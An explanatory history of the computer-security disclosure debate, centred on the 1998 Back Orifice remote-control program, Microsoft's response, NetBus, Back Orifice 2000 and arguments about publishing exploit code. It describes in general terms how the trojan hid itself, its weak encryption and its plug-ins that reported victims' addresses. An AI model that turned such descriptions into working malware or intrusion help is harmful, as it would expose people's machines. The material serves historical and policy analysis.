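# Back Orifice and the disclosure debate: did publishing exploit tools improve or worsen security?

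## How security flaws were reported before 1998

The disclosure debate is a long-running argument in computer security about what someone who finds a software flaw should do with the knowledge. The finder can tell only the company that sells the software, a closed circle of people, or everyone, and can include a working program that exploits the flaw. Publishing a flaw warns the people who run the software and puts pressure on the company to fix it, but it also shows attackers how to break in. The debate was at least ten years old when one of its best-known episodes came in August 1998. That month, the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a free program for secretly controlling Windows machines.

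### The life of a flaw

In 1993 nearly every vendor of Unix, the operating system that ran much of the early internet, shipped a mail program called sendmail with the same serious flaw. Dan Farmer of Sun Microsystems and Wietse Venema of Eindhoven University of Technology described it that year in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*. The case shows most of the stages a flaw goes through.

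A vulnerability is a mistake or weakness in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Sendmail, for example, accepted a command where it should have accepted only a mail address, and ran the command. The vendors' versions all descended from common source code, so many of them had the mistake.

An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. For this one a few typed lines were enough: the attacker connected to the mail service and gave, as the sender's address, a command to mail back the machine's password file. Exploit code that someone writes to show that a flaw is real, and not to do damage, is a proof of concept. An attack tool is a packaged program that lets a person attack or control systems without understanding how it works, and it need not use any vulnerability at all. People who depend on such tools are known as script kiddies. (Writers do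 not always keep these words apart, and some say "exploit" when they mean the packaged tool.)

A patch is the vendor's fix for a flaw, and remediation is the user's work of installing it or closing the hole another way, such as switching off the service. Years can pass between the patch and remediation. When Farmer and Venema wrote, only one variant of sendmail reportedly had repairs for all the recent flaws, so administrators running any other variant were still exposed. Attempts to keep the details secret had already failed, because discussions of the flaw on mailing lists and newsgroups had revealed how to exploit it in some versions.

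### The window of exposure

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security monitoring company, drew this sequence as a graph that both sides of the debate can use. *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure* (Schneier, 2000) divides the life of a flaw into five phases and plots danger against time. The curve starts near zero, climbs, and then falls slowly.

| Phase | What begins it | Danger |
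|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor ships the flawed software | Almost none, since nobody knows of the flaw |
| 2 | Someone discovers the flaw | Anywhere from none to enormous, depending on who knows |
| 3 | Someone announces it | Rising, as more people learn of it |
| 4 | Someone publishes an automatic attack tool | Far higher, since attackers no longer need skill |
| 5 | The vendor issues a patch | Falling as people install it, but never quite to zero |

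The window of exposure is the area under the curve of danger over time, or ∫ D(t) dt over the flaw's whole life, where D(t) is the danger at time t. Schneier described this in words and did not define a unit for danger, so the model cannot be used on its own to determine which policy is better. It does show the tradeoff between the two sides, since a low curve that runs for five years can enclose as much area as a tall spike that lasts a month.

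Secrecy is meant to limit how many people can attack on any given day, because fewer know how the attack works or can get hold of a tool. Publication is meant to shorten the period of exposure, because a vendor whose customers have all read about a flaw has a reason to hurry. The drawback of each method can offset its benefit, since a vendor may take its time fixing a secret flaw, while every attacker can use a published one until the patch arrives.

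Schneier thought secrecy and publication both worked better in theory than in practice. Nobody can enforce secrecy, since a second person may find the same flaw and publish it. Publication can push a vendor to release a patch sooner, but it cannot make administrators install it. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card data through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, even though a patch had been available for a year and a half. Some phases can also come out of order or not at all. A fast enough patch forestalls the announcement and the tool, and some flaws never get a patch.

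### Quiet reports, the Morris worm and CERT

In the early years of computer networks, a person who found a security flaw told the vendor privately and did nothing more. The vendor was then supposed to fix it, but Schneier (2001), in *Full Disclosure*, recalled that vendors had little reason to do so and some threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

A worm released by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, strained this arrangement by attacking known weaknesses. It began copying itself across the internet on 2 November 1988, guessing passwords and slowing connections, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). It infected several thousand computers through weak passwords and known vulnerabilities, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

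That last fact impressed some administrators more than the damage did. In *Unix System Security*, a Usenet discussion from January 1990, the Australian systems programmer David Newall expressed gratitude to the worm's author because well-known holes that nobody had bothered to close were suddenly closed. Newall wondered whether the author might have done better by "posting the program, not running it", an early and very blunt form of the argument for publishing attack code. Another participant took the opposite side, wanting to hear about fixes as quickly as possible but fearing that details of open holes would reach "persons of unknown responsibility".

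In response to the worm, DARPA (1988), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in December 1988, with its coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The centre was to help in emergencies and serve as a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. People reported flaws to CERT, which checked them, alerted the vendors and eventually published an advisory.

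CERT's delay in disclosing vulnerabilities was contentious. Richard Pethia, who managed CERT, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that, unless there was a major threat, it disclosed no vulnerability until a repair or workaround existed, with directions for installing it. He argued that raw details would help intruders first, because they formed a close community that shared new methods quickly, while overworked administrators struggled to keep up.

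Critics replied that such a rule let vendors decide when, or whether, the public would learn of a flaw. Because CERT waited for a fix before publishing, vendors faced no consequences for doing nothing, and according to Schneier, many flaws stayed open for years. CERT later set vendors a limit of 45 days. Schneier was writing afterwards and favoured publication, but Pethia's own testimony partly supports his account. Pethia saw no sign that the security features of most products were improving, and thought vendors would keep putting speed to market first until customers demanded otherwise.

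Pethia's figures also loosely fit the complaint. In 1995 CERT received an average of 35 reports of new vulnerabilities a quarter, or about 140 over the year, and issued 18 advisories. Some reports may have repeated others, and one advisory could cover several flaws, but most of the reports probably did not lead to a public warning within the year.

### Zardoz, the closed list

Administrators who wanted more detail than CERT gave out, and wanted it sooner, could apply to join a private mailing list. The best known was nicknamed Zardoz, after the computer that hosted it. Its owner, Neil Gorsuch, wrote in *Security mailing list* (1989) that it existed to warn administrators of serious dangers before they became common knowledge, and that most of its messages explained specific holes and how to fix them. Gorsuch rejected "security through obscurity", the belief that a system is safe if outsiders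 do not know how it works, but he also did not want to give break-in methods to everyone, and he called the list "an excellent compromise".

The compromise depended on keeping the wrong people out, so Gorsuch screened applicants carefully. A typical member ran the systems of a large university or company, or handled security for a large vendor. Applicants had to write from an address that Gorsuch could check against the public registers of network sites. He did not accept mail from the administrator's account on a departmental workstation, because such machines were easy to break into.

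By about February 1990, two Australian hackers, Phoenix and Electron, had got hold of the Zardoz archive, according to HackerNoon's *Page 1 The New York Times*, a reprinted chapter of the 1997 book *Underground* by Suelette Dreyfus and Julian Assange. The archive explained unpatched security holes, which made it very useful to intruders. The list's members had seen this danger but disagreed about how to handle it. Some posted only hints about new bugs, according to Duo, while others objected that the list was useless unless everybody explained exactly how to exploit a hole. The last issue on record dates from 1991.

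### Bugtraq, the open list

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join. *From subversives to CEOs* (2022), Goerzen and Coleman's history of how hackers became security professionals, describes it as a meeting place for system administrators, academics, vendors' staff and hackers, groups that otherwise had little to do with one another. Some of the hackers were still breaking into computers. At first the list had no moderator, so reports did not have to go through an intermediary who might remove the useful details.

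More than half of the messages from the first archived week of Bugtraq (1993) have a CERT advisory in the subject line. A hacker, Peter Shipley, sent the first of these, about a recent advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied to thank him for supplying exactly the right information "without a bunch of legal noise".

Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, restated the charter eleven months later, when the list had about 2,000 members. Subscribers were to explain Unix security holes in detail, including how to exploit and close each one. According to the next lines of the charter, the list was not intended to be about breaking into systems. Both statements could be sincere, but the same message could help readers secure a system or break into one, and Chasin could not know how each reader would use it. When moderation began in June 1995, Chasin gave noise on the list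 as the reason, not the danger of the material.

The practice of publishing every detail of a vulnerability, often with exploit code and whether or not a patch exists, became known as full disclosure. Goerzen and Coleman report that some opponents thought forcing vendors to act in this way amounted to extortion. In a December 1994 debate, reproduced in the security blog flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a finder who had sent the details of a flaw to CERT asked the others for "a little patience". The finder wanted administrators in distant places to have time to put up defences, and other vendors to have time to check their own code, before anybody posted an attack script.

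### SATAN

The first big public alarm over a security tool was about SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which Farmer and Venema had announced in their 1993 paper. SATAN contacted each machine in a given set over the network, identified the services it was running, and compared the results with a list of weaknesses. The version that CERT examined shortly before the release checked for eleven kinds, including flaws in sendmail and carelessly shared file systems. For each problem, it printed a short description and a pointer to the patch or workaround. SATAN did not exploit the weaknesses it found. But it worked as well on a stranger's network as on one's own, and anyone who could program could add tests.

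Farmer and Venema conceded that some readers would use their material to break into systems. They argued that intruders were already using these methods every day and sharing them freely, and that most insecure sites were insecure because their administrators had no easy way to learn what an attack looked like. They also reported that colleagues who heard about the tool usually asked "may I have a copy of it?" even as they said it sounded dangerous and should not go to everybody.

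People grew nervous as SATAN's release on 5 April 1995 approached. Three weeks before it, Mark Roed's *"SATAN" SECURITY SOFTWARE* (1995), posted to Bugtraq from a US defence network, asked for a list of fixes and attached a news report that the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy. The *Oakland Tribune* compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5000 addresses", a line later quoted in *PROTECTING NETWORKS WITH SATAN* (O'Reilly, 1998). CERT Coordination Center's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory issued two days before the release, was calmer. It told administrators that the flaws were not new, but that an easy and widely available way to find them raised the threat to any site that had not fixed them, and it explained how to do so.

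The feared catastrophe did not happen. Within a week Christopher Klaus, who wrote a competing scanner, joked on Bugtraq, "Looks like we survived". Stephen Potter (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, quoted the remark and largely agreed, though he disliked hearing it from a competitor. A week is too short to judge by, and the longer record is harder to interpret. CERT Coordination Center's *CERT(sm) Coordination Center Statistics* show that reported incidents rose 3 per cent, from 2,341 in 1994 to 2,412 in 1995, after rising 75 per cent the year before. CERT attributed this slowdown, which might seem to support SATAN's defenders, to other causes: newer response teams were taking some of the reports, sites were handling more incidents themselves, and its own staff had become better at recognising several reports as one attack.

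Some evidence also supported the other side. CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (July 1995) reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between machines, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread. Three of SATAN's eleven checks concerned NFS. However, CERT did not mention SATAN and had published advice on those weaknesses in 1994, so the scanner may have had nothing to do with the increase. SATAN did no visible large-scale harm, but nobody measured the small-scale harm or how many administrators ran it and repaired what it found.

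Schneier observed that people had "vilified" Farmer for writing a scanner of this kind, but that by 2001 companies were selling such scanners as ordinary products.

Three positions came out of these years. Supporters of full disclosure say that whoever finds a flaw should publish everything, including working exploit code, because users can then defend themselves and vendors can no longer delay a fix. Supporters of nondisclosure say that the details, especially attack tools, should stay with the vendor or a closed group, because publication helps attackers more than it helps the people who have to patch. Supporters of coordinated disclosure, formerly called "responsible disclosure", say that the finder should tell the vendor first and publish when a patch is ready or a deadline has passed.

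## What Back Orifice did and how Microsoft answered

All three positions assume that somebody has found a flaw and that the vendor could fix it. Back Orifice, a program by the group Cult of the Dead Cow (founded in 1984), fits that assumption badly because it relied on functions that Microsoft had built and documented.

Cult of the Dead Cow announced Back Orifice on 21 July 1998 in a press release, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, which credited the program to a member with the pseudonym Sir Dystic. The group showed it on 1 August at DEF CON 6, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and by its own account released it for download on 3 August. Microsoft gave the release date as 21 July, the date of the press release. The name was a pun on BackOffice, Microsoft's suite of server products.

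### The server and the client

Back Orifice consisted of a server and a client. An operator anywhere on the internet used the client to send commands to the server, a file of about 120 kilobytes that ran on the victim's computer. It was called the server because it waited for requests and carried them out.

Someone had to run the Back Orifice server file once. It then copied itself into the Windows system folder, deleted the original file and ran every time the computer started. It could also be hidden inside another program, which would still run normally, so the person who opened that program had no reason to suspect anything.

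According to the Cult of the Dead Cow's download page, *Back Orifice Windows Remote Administration Tool*, the program let its operator read, copy and delete files, record every keystroke, capture the screen, take pictures through an attached camera and collect stored passwords. The operator could also start and stop programs, put messages on the victim's screen, lock up the machine, or relay connections through it to other computers. Other programmers could add functions by writing plug-ins. The group boasted that the program gave the operator more control than the person at the keyboard had.

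A Tech Monitor correspondent soon confirmed most of the list by accidentally installing the server on a company PC. The correspondent had downloaded the program for research and needed "a couple of frantic emails" to get rid of it.

### Why Windows 95 and 98 allowed it

On Windows 95 and 98, any program could do anything to the machine. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, contrasted this with Unix, where an attacker would first have to gain the administrator's privileges. He thought the Windows design might have made some sense when desktop computers stood alone, because anyone who could run a program was sitting in front of the machine, but he called it absurd on the internet.

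Stored passwords increased the damage Back Orifice could do. Windows saved users' passwords for dial-up accounts, websites and shared network drives, and a program could retrieve them through an ordinary documented function. The group said that Windows stored these passwords as readable text. David Bovee, a security engineer who analysed Back Orifice for the internet provider Verio Northwest, said they were encrypted but found that the encryption gave little protection. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Remote Administrative Command GUI Wreaks Havoc on Windows* (1998), he reported that Back Orifice "trivially decrypted" his screen saver password.

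Back Orifice was also easy to hide. It did not appear in the list of running programs that a suspicious user would check by pressing Ctrl-Alt-Delete. A user could find and stop it with a more thorough process viewer, but Windows 95 did not come with one, and Windows 98 did not install its own by default.

### MS98-010 and the line-by-line reply

Microsoft answered on 4 August, the day after the release, with security bulletin MS98-010. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) reprinted that first version with a reply beside almost every sentence. Microsoft revised the bulletin twice, and the surviving version, Microsoft (1998), is dated 12 August. Readers can compare the two texts to see which claims the company kept.

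Microsoft's main argument was that an attack needed "a very specific chain of events". The user had to install the program or be tricked into installing it, and the attacker had to know the machine's internet address and be able to connect to it directly.

The group replied that the user did not have to install the server. It only had to run, and other flaws in Windows sometimes let an attacker run a program without the user's knowledge. This was a fair correction, although any such flaw would be separate from Back Orifice and Microsoft could patch it. The group added that it was easy to persuade an average user to download a program from a stranger. Microsoft had allowed for this with the words "or be tricked", so the two sides mainly disagreed about how often it would happen. Events supported the group's view. ISS's *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998), an alert issued on 10 September by the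 security company Internet Security Systems, warned that a program called BoSniffer, presented as a tool for removing Back Orifice, was a copy of Back Orifice.

The Back Orifice client could search a range of addresses for machines running the server. Microsoft's first statement had reassured customers whose internet provider gave them a changing address, but the group pointed out that the new address usually fell in the same range as the old one.

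Microsoft and the group came closer to agreeing about firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet. Microsoft first wrote as if any firewall would be enough. The group replied that Back Orifice could use any channel a firewall left open, and that hundreds of thousands of home users dialled in without a firewall. But the group also recommended "a good, properly configured firewall" as the best protection available, and Microsoft later used almost the same phrase.

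| Point | Microsoft's first text, as the group quoted it | Microsoft's text of 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Changing addresses | Machines with a changing address are generally not vulnerable | Claim absent |
| Firewalls | The attack fails if there is a firewall in between | The attack fails if there is a "properly configured" firewall |
| Network security | Back Orifice does not compromise the security of a Windows network | Claim absent; the program "could introduce security vulnerabilities" where someone installs it |
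| Windows 95 and 98 | Their security features generally let people use the internet safely | Neither is "designed to be resistant to all forms and intensities of attacks" |

Microsoft did not explain the changes, and customers may have influenced them as much as the hackers did. In the last and largest concession, Microsoft now described Windows 95 and 98 as consumer products that balanced security against ease of use and freedom of choice, and advised people who needed more security to consider Windows NT, its system for businesses.

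The group also conceded that Back Orifice did not yet run on Windows NT and that the server had only the rights of the person using the computer. The second concession seems to conflict with the boast on the download page, but they can both be true if the boast meant that the operator had much better software than the user for exercising the same rights.

Microsoft took this last point to mean that NT customers faced no threat. Bovee disagreed, because people who used Windows 95 at work often stored the passwords for their company's NT network on the same machine. An attacker who collected those passwords could log in to the network as an ordinary user and then look for a way to gain more rights. Bovee was inferring this risk and had not yet seen Back Orifice decrypt that kind of password file.

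The group published an e-mail of 4 August in which Scott Culp, a Microsoft security manager, asked to discuss "the security vulnerabilities you believe it exploits". The group said that it phoned Culp immediately, but that Microsoft announced later that day that it had received no response. Only the group's account of this exchange is on record. Its account of the weeks before the release mentions press releases, the first more than a month ahead, but no private report to Microsoft. It justified this by saying that Microsoft had shown little interest in earlier reports of security holes.

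### Exposing a bug and exposing a design

Microsoft insisted that Back Orifice "does not expose or exploit any security issue". The group also said that the program exploited no bugs, and that it used only documented functions. Microsoft concluded that Windows was not at fault, but the group thought the absence of a bug made things worse, because Windows was working as intended. The group says that when Culp asked about vulnerabilities, it told him the biggest one it knew of was "Windows 95/98 itself", and that he agreed.

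A bug is behaviour that a program's designers did not intend. The sendmail flaw was a bug, and a vendor could correct it without changing what sendmail was for. A design weakness is harder to remove because the dangerous behaviour is part of how the product is meant to work. Microsoft could have blocked Back Orifice's server file, but another program could have called the same functions and worked just as well. No single patch could solve this, since legitimate software used those functions too. In Schneier's five phases, the attack tool had been released, but the last phase, the patch, could not begin. Users could detect and remove the program or switch to a different operating system.

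Microsoft advised users to run only software from known sources, preferably digitally signed to prove its origin. The group objected that this would leave people with only large companies' products, when much of the pleasure of PCs had come from small programs that people wrote and shared. It wanted Windows to let users monitor and block each program's access to the disk and system settings, so that even a malicious program could do no damage.

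Deth Veggie, the group's spokesman, later compared Microsoft to Ford in the 1970s telling owners of the Pinto, a car notorious for fires after rear-end collisions, that they would be fine if nobody hit them from behind. The Outline's *Behind the scenes with the hacktivists who took on Microsoft* describes footage of the remark. Jason Garms, who managed Windows NT security, gave the opposing view in an interview published by Microsoft (1999). He said that people had written such programs for every kind of computer and that "the flaw is actually Back Orifice itself".

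Garms was partly right. On any ordinary system of the time, a program could read the files of a user who agreed to run it. Limited privileges would have made it harder for Back Orifice to install itself in the system folder and hide, but would not have protected that user's files. The program was therefore good evidence that Windows 95 and 98 gave every program too much power, but weaker evidence that a better design would have stopped this kind of attack.

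This is also why people disagreed about what to call it. Tech Monitor reported that Back Orifice worked by "exploiting long-standing vulnerabilities", but the group's own account of the code contradicts this. ISS's *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998), an alert of 6 August, used the word "backdoor" for a program that lets someone return to a machine without normal authorisation and without exploiting a vulnerability. CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, had only a provisional entry, which UC Davis' *Back Orifice* reproduces: "A hacker utility or Trojan Horse is installed on a system". That wording treats the program's presence as the problem, rather than a flaw in Windows.

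"Exploit tool" is therefore a poor description of Back Orifice. It was an attack tool, since it let people with little skill take over a machine, but it contained no exploit. The earlier tool SATAN looked for weaknesses but did not take control of machines. Back Orifice was also a remote administration tool, and the group named technical support and monitoring employees as legitimate uses. Microsoft complained, accurately, that the group alternately called it an administrative tool and proof of a security hole, though a program can be both.

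### Downloads, detection and misuse

The group claimed at least 35,000 downloads by the night of 7 August 1998, and 300,000 from its own site and others by July 1999. Nobody outside the group appears to have checked either figure. Downloads also don't measure the number of victims, because journalists, administrators and security companies downloaded the program too, and a single copy could infect many machines. Frank Knobbe, a security consultant, told Enterprise Systems Journal that "people will nuke themselves silly." He worried most about curious employees who would try the program on the company network.

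In its alert of 6 August, three days after the release, ISS explained how to find and remove the server. ISS had also broken the encryption. Back Orifice turned the operator's password into a two-byte key, which has only 65,536 possible values, and every command began with the same eight characters. ISS tried keys until those characters appeared, which took a few seconds at most on an ordinary PC, and could then order the server to shut itself down. This helped administrators, but it also left infected machines open to anyone who could intercept the traffic and do the same.

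New attack software appeared just as fast. On 10 August someone announced on Bugtraq that source code for a Unix client was available, according to *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998), in which the Australian response team AUSCERT passed on the ISS alert. By September the group's website offered four plug-ins. One hid the server inside almost any other program. Two others sent the attacker the address of a newly infected machine, by e-mail or in a chat room, so the attacker no longer had to know or search for it, which had been the second requirement in Microsoft's account of an attack.

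The September alert from ISS is the best early evidence of misuse. The company had noticed an increase in compromised machines since the release and had received over fifty e-mails from people asking for help with Back Orifice or a similar program, NetBus. Many infected machines were announcing their presence in a public chat channel called #bo_owned. ISS sold a product that detected Back Orifice, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But most victims would never have written to ISS, and many would not have known they were victims.

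The internet provider MindSpring told the FBI that attackers had infected some of its customers' computers, according to The Outline, which drew on files that members of the group obtained in 2014. *BOBastard.com* (North-Best, 2019), a request for further records, says one FBI file describes a website that published those customers' usernames and passwords. The group denied any part in this beyond releasing the program. The FBI's Atlanta office found no evidence of a crime in its jurisdiction and closed the investigation.

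In February 2001, infected student computers at a large American university sent thousands of messages to a mail host in Australia and overwhelmed its servers. A plug-in meant to e-mail each machine's address to the attacker had caused the flood. Three people needed eight days to trace and remove the infections (Knudsen, 2002, *Tracking the Back Orifice Trojan On a University Network*). Knudsen thought the group that released Back Orifice could have found a less harmful way to raise awareness.

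Cult of the Dead Cow had addressed that criticism within days of the release. Its *Morality Alert*, dated 6 August 1998, asked whether publishing the program had been immoral, attacked Microsoft's dealings with the Chinese government, and left the verdict to "history and human conscience". It did not discuss the people whose machines strangers might take over.

### NetBus

Carl-Fredrik Neikter, a Swedish programmer, had published a similar program, NetBus, in March 1998, about five months before Back Orifice. Hayden (2000) notes in *NetBus* that Neikter promoted the program as a remote administration tool, though its name means roughly "NetPrank" in Swedish.

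NetBus did most of what Back Orifice did, and could also open the CD drive and listen through the microphone. It was easier to detect because it always used the same channel and sent its name and version to anyone who connected. ISS also found a way to connect without its password. Microsoft was right that Back Orifice did not run on Windows NT, but NetBus already did.

According to ISS, NetBus had been available for some time, but attackers had begun to use it widely only "recently", meaning around the time Back Orifice was in the news. The timing suggests that publicity for Back Orifice drew attackers to NetBus, though NetBus might have spread anyway.

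The worst documented harm from either program involved NetBus. In 1999 someone used it to put about 3,500 images of child sexual abuse on the work computer of a legal scholar at Lund University in Sweden. System administrators found the images and assumed the scholar had downloaded them. The scholar lost the research post and left the country after being publicly named. A court acquitted the scholar only in late 2004, after finding that someone had controlled the computer through NetBus.

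### Back Orifice 2000

The group launched a second version at DEF CON 7 on 10 July 1999, with videos, shrieking sound effects and a mock sermon. DilDog, a member who had rewritten nearly all of the program, told the audience that the first version had "only ended up being widely used by home PCs", IT World Canada reported, and that the new one was for corporate networks.

Back Orifice 2000 ran on Windows NT, which Microsoft had recommended a year earlier to people who needed more security. NT had separate accounts and limited privileges, but the usual way of setting it up left many of its safeguards unused. Before the release, Garms suspected that only an administrator could install the program on NT, and thought that good practice would therefore protect companies. Schneier was less confident, and wrote that Microsoft itself assumed most users had administrator access to their own desktop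 machines. NT also needed more than 300 checks and changes after installation to make it secure.

The new version also offered much stronger encryption as a plug-in, and the group published the source code so that anyone could alter it. Security companies were again quick to detect the program. ISS announced within 48 hours that it had decoded the protocols and encryption algorithms, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Back Orifice Back Again* (1999). By 13 July, three companies had told ITPro Today's reviewer that their products could find it (*Back Orifice 2000*, 1999). Altered copies were a harder problem. One antivirus company doubted that many people had the skill to change so large a program enough to escape a scanner. The reviewer thought this naive, and Schneier doubted that anyone would ever find all the variants.

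The launch did little to support the group's claim that the program was a professional product. The group threw about half a dozen CDs to the crowd, and an ISS employee who caught one found computer viruses on it alongside the program.

Microsoft's case against Back Orifice 2000 relied on its stealth mode, which hid the program from the person at the machine. The company accepted that remote control was legitimate but said that stealth served only to make the program hard to detect. Cult of the Dead Cow gave a good reply in a press release of 19 July, *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K*, which quotes Microsoft's documentation for its own remote-control product, Systems Management Server (SMS). An administrator could set up SMS so that there was "never any visible or audible indication" of a remote session, and Microsoft said customers had asked for this. The group added that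 stealth was off by default in Back Orifice 2000, and challenged Microsoft to recall every copy of SMS.

Some of the press sided with the group. The Register's *Microsoft, stealth bombing and the hacker challenge* (1999) repeated the comparison and accused Microsoft's publicists of "black arts". Schneier at first called the difference "primarily marketing spin", but then added that although other remote control programs also had stealth modes, Back Orifice was better at hiding and had more subversive functions. ITPro Today's reviewer tried the program and was impressed by its power, but found that it could disguise itself as Internet Explorer and leave almost no trace. The reviewer thought this disguise revealed the real motive behind the program.

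The SMS documentation refutes Microsoft's claim that stealth has no legitimate purpose, but it doesn't make the two products equivalent. SMS was a tool for administrators who already ran the machines, and Microsoft told them in its documentation to check company policy and local law before monitoring anyone without notice. Back Orifice 2000 could be attached to any other program, and Garms objected that the server installed itself without asking the person at the keyboard.

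## The case for publishing working attack code

Cult of the Dead Cow released a finished tool, but most of the arguments for doing so came from people defending the publication of less, such as a bug report detailed enough to act on. Supporters of full disclosure agreed that the public should learn about flaws but disagreed about how much to publish. A good reason for publishing some information may not justify publishing more.

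### Details, demonstrations and tools

The most limited form of publication covers only the flaw, the affected versions and how to fix it. Publishing a proof of concept goes further, and publishing a packaged attack tool goes furthest.

In 1999 Rauch, in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, described full disclosure as spreading information about flaws, and denied that it was about publishing particular exploits. Rauch had co-founded SecurityFocus, the company that maintained Bugtraq, but the list's own rules went further. Aleph One (1996), in *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, invited "exploit programs, scripts or detailed processes" along with patches and workarounds. (Aleph One was the pseudonym of Elias Levy, the list's moderator.)

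Disclosure can stop short of working attack code. Josh Bressers of Red Hat, drafting rules for another mailing list in 2008, wanted test cases that triggered a flaw but not code that could break into a machine. In November 2026 the security firm Calif explained how it had exploited Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java software that many web servers run on. According to Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*, Calif withheld its exploits for specific applications, and each target needed its own. Skilled readers learned a great deal from Calif's explanation, which gave script kiddies nothing to run.

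Aleph One (1999), in *Administrivia*, advised people who found a flaw to contact the vendor before publishing, wait a week or two for an answer, and then allow a reasonable time for a fix. They could skip this if attackers already seemed to be using the flaw or if nobody supported the product any more. Aleph One still preferred posting a flaw without warning the vendor over keeping quiet about it.

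### Getting the vendor to act

Schneier set out the case in a November 2001 essay replying to Microsoft's Scott Culp, who had called the publication of such details "information anarchy". Schneier argued that vendors ignored private reports because insecure software cost them almost nothing, since the market did not punish them and the law did not hold them liable. Until that changed, he thought, publicity was the only way to make them act. He believed it had mostly worked, and that vendors who used to belittle flaws now hurried to fix them.

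The argument works only if the vendor could fix the flaw but would rather not, and if its customers care enough about the bad publicity to hurt its business. More pressure does much less for a vendor that already takes the flaws seriously and is working as fast as it can. According to a ProPublica story on Techdirt's *vulnerabilities* page, for example, Microsoft's engineers were trying in spring 2026 to keep up with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic that had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April alone.

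People still publish flaws during disputes with vendors. Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026) describes the latest of several Windows flaws published by a researcher who was in a public dispute with Microsoft. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), Space Rogue, who belonged to the 1990s hacker group L0pht, still defends such releases when a vendor refuses to act.

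In a Usenet thread that began with *It's becoming obvious that* (Stromberg, 2001), D. J. Bernstein, a programmer known for secure software, argued for publishing at once, with a working exploit, to punish programmers for bad code as well as to speed up patches: "They gave us bad software; they deserve to panic." He thought the fear of punishment would make them write better software in future. This argument applies even to vendors who answer reports promptly, but it requires that programmers can avoid such mistakes and that they suffer most of the punishment. Others in the thread replied that users would suffer first, and that many of the programmers were unpaid volunteers. Richard Hamilton objected that a threat works only until someone carries it out, so a person who publishes a flaw immediately has no leverage left. Bernstein could reply that publication would still deter other programmers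 who saw it happen.

### "That vulnerability is completely theoretical"

A vendor can deny a vague report, and can call a detailed one theoretical if no code comes with it. Schneier therefore wanted details in a form that both people and computers could read. He cited Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's encryption system for digital video, but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the attack as theoretical. Without evidence of their own, buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

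L0pht turned the same complaint into a slogan. On its website, the group quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical" and replied underneath, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992." OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* (2017) tried to reconstruct the story, but former members remembered the occasion differently and nobody could say for certain which flaw Microsoft had meant. A better-documented case involves sendmail. L0pht member Mudge wrote at the top of an exploit for version 8.7.5 that sendmail's author, Eric Allman, had denied to his face that the program contained any flaw of that kind.

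Attack code can also persuade people inside a company. In *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, McClure and Scambray (2000) asked whether an administrator would get a security budget sooner by telling the manager that the network was insecure or by "showing him his cracked password".

These examples show that working code is convincing, but not that everyone needs a copy. A finder can send an exploit to the vendor privately, and an administrator can crack the manager's password privately too. Publishing code becomes necessary when the vendor has seen the proof and still publicly denies the problem, or when customers won't take anyone's word for it, but even then a proof of concept is enough.

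Schneier also considered demonstration code the only way to verify that a patch worked. A user could run it before and after installing the patch and see whether the attack still succeeded. This argument doesn't support publishing code before a patch exists, and it applies only if the code is genuine. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake, AI-written proofs of concept are now common for prominent flaws. Peterson's team at the security company VulnCheck reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups between January and mid-August 2026, and found that many supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub contained no exploit code. A user who tested a patch with a fake would see the attack fail and might wrongly conclude that the machine was safe.

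### What attackers know already

Full disclosure looks much less dangerous if attackers already know about the flaw. According to Rauch, exploits often circulated among attackers for months or even years before the vendor learned of the flaw. Others surfaced between the report and the patch, either because someone leaked the report or because a second person had found the same flaw. A recent case may be an example of a second person finding the same flaw. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* that a researcher using the name "bikini" began publishing exploits in June 2026 without telling the software's maintainers, and eventually released more than 30. One was for a serious flaw in libssh2, a widely used networking library. VulnCheck had announced that flaw through formal channels and credited someone else with reporting it.

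This argument works only if the attackers who already know about a flaw are so numerous or so dangerous that telling the others adds little danger. Schneier's own model makes this condition hard to meet for a packaged tool, because he thought the danger rose "by orders of magnitude" when one appeared, even if some attackers had known about the flaw before.

Schneier also argued that people who are unaware of a known flaw make decisions with "substandard data", and that full disclosure gives everyone the same information at the same moment. This argument does not depend on how many attackers know about the flaw. In *List Charter*, Rouse (2002), a working administrator, similarly wanted the earliest possible warning from anyone, including exploit code and traces of real attacks.

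An early warning helps only if the reader can act on it. For Java4Shell, administrators could act on the details alone, without an exploit. The details showed that the flaw affected only certain versions of Java on certain recent Intel and AMD processors, and that administrators who could not update yet could switch off the faulty code with a single setting. A home user in 1998 could have done much less with such a warning.

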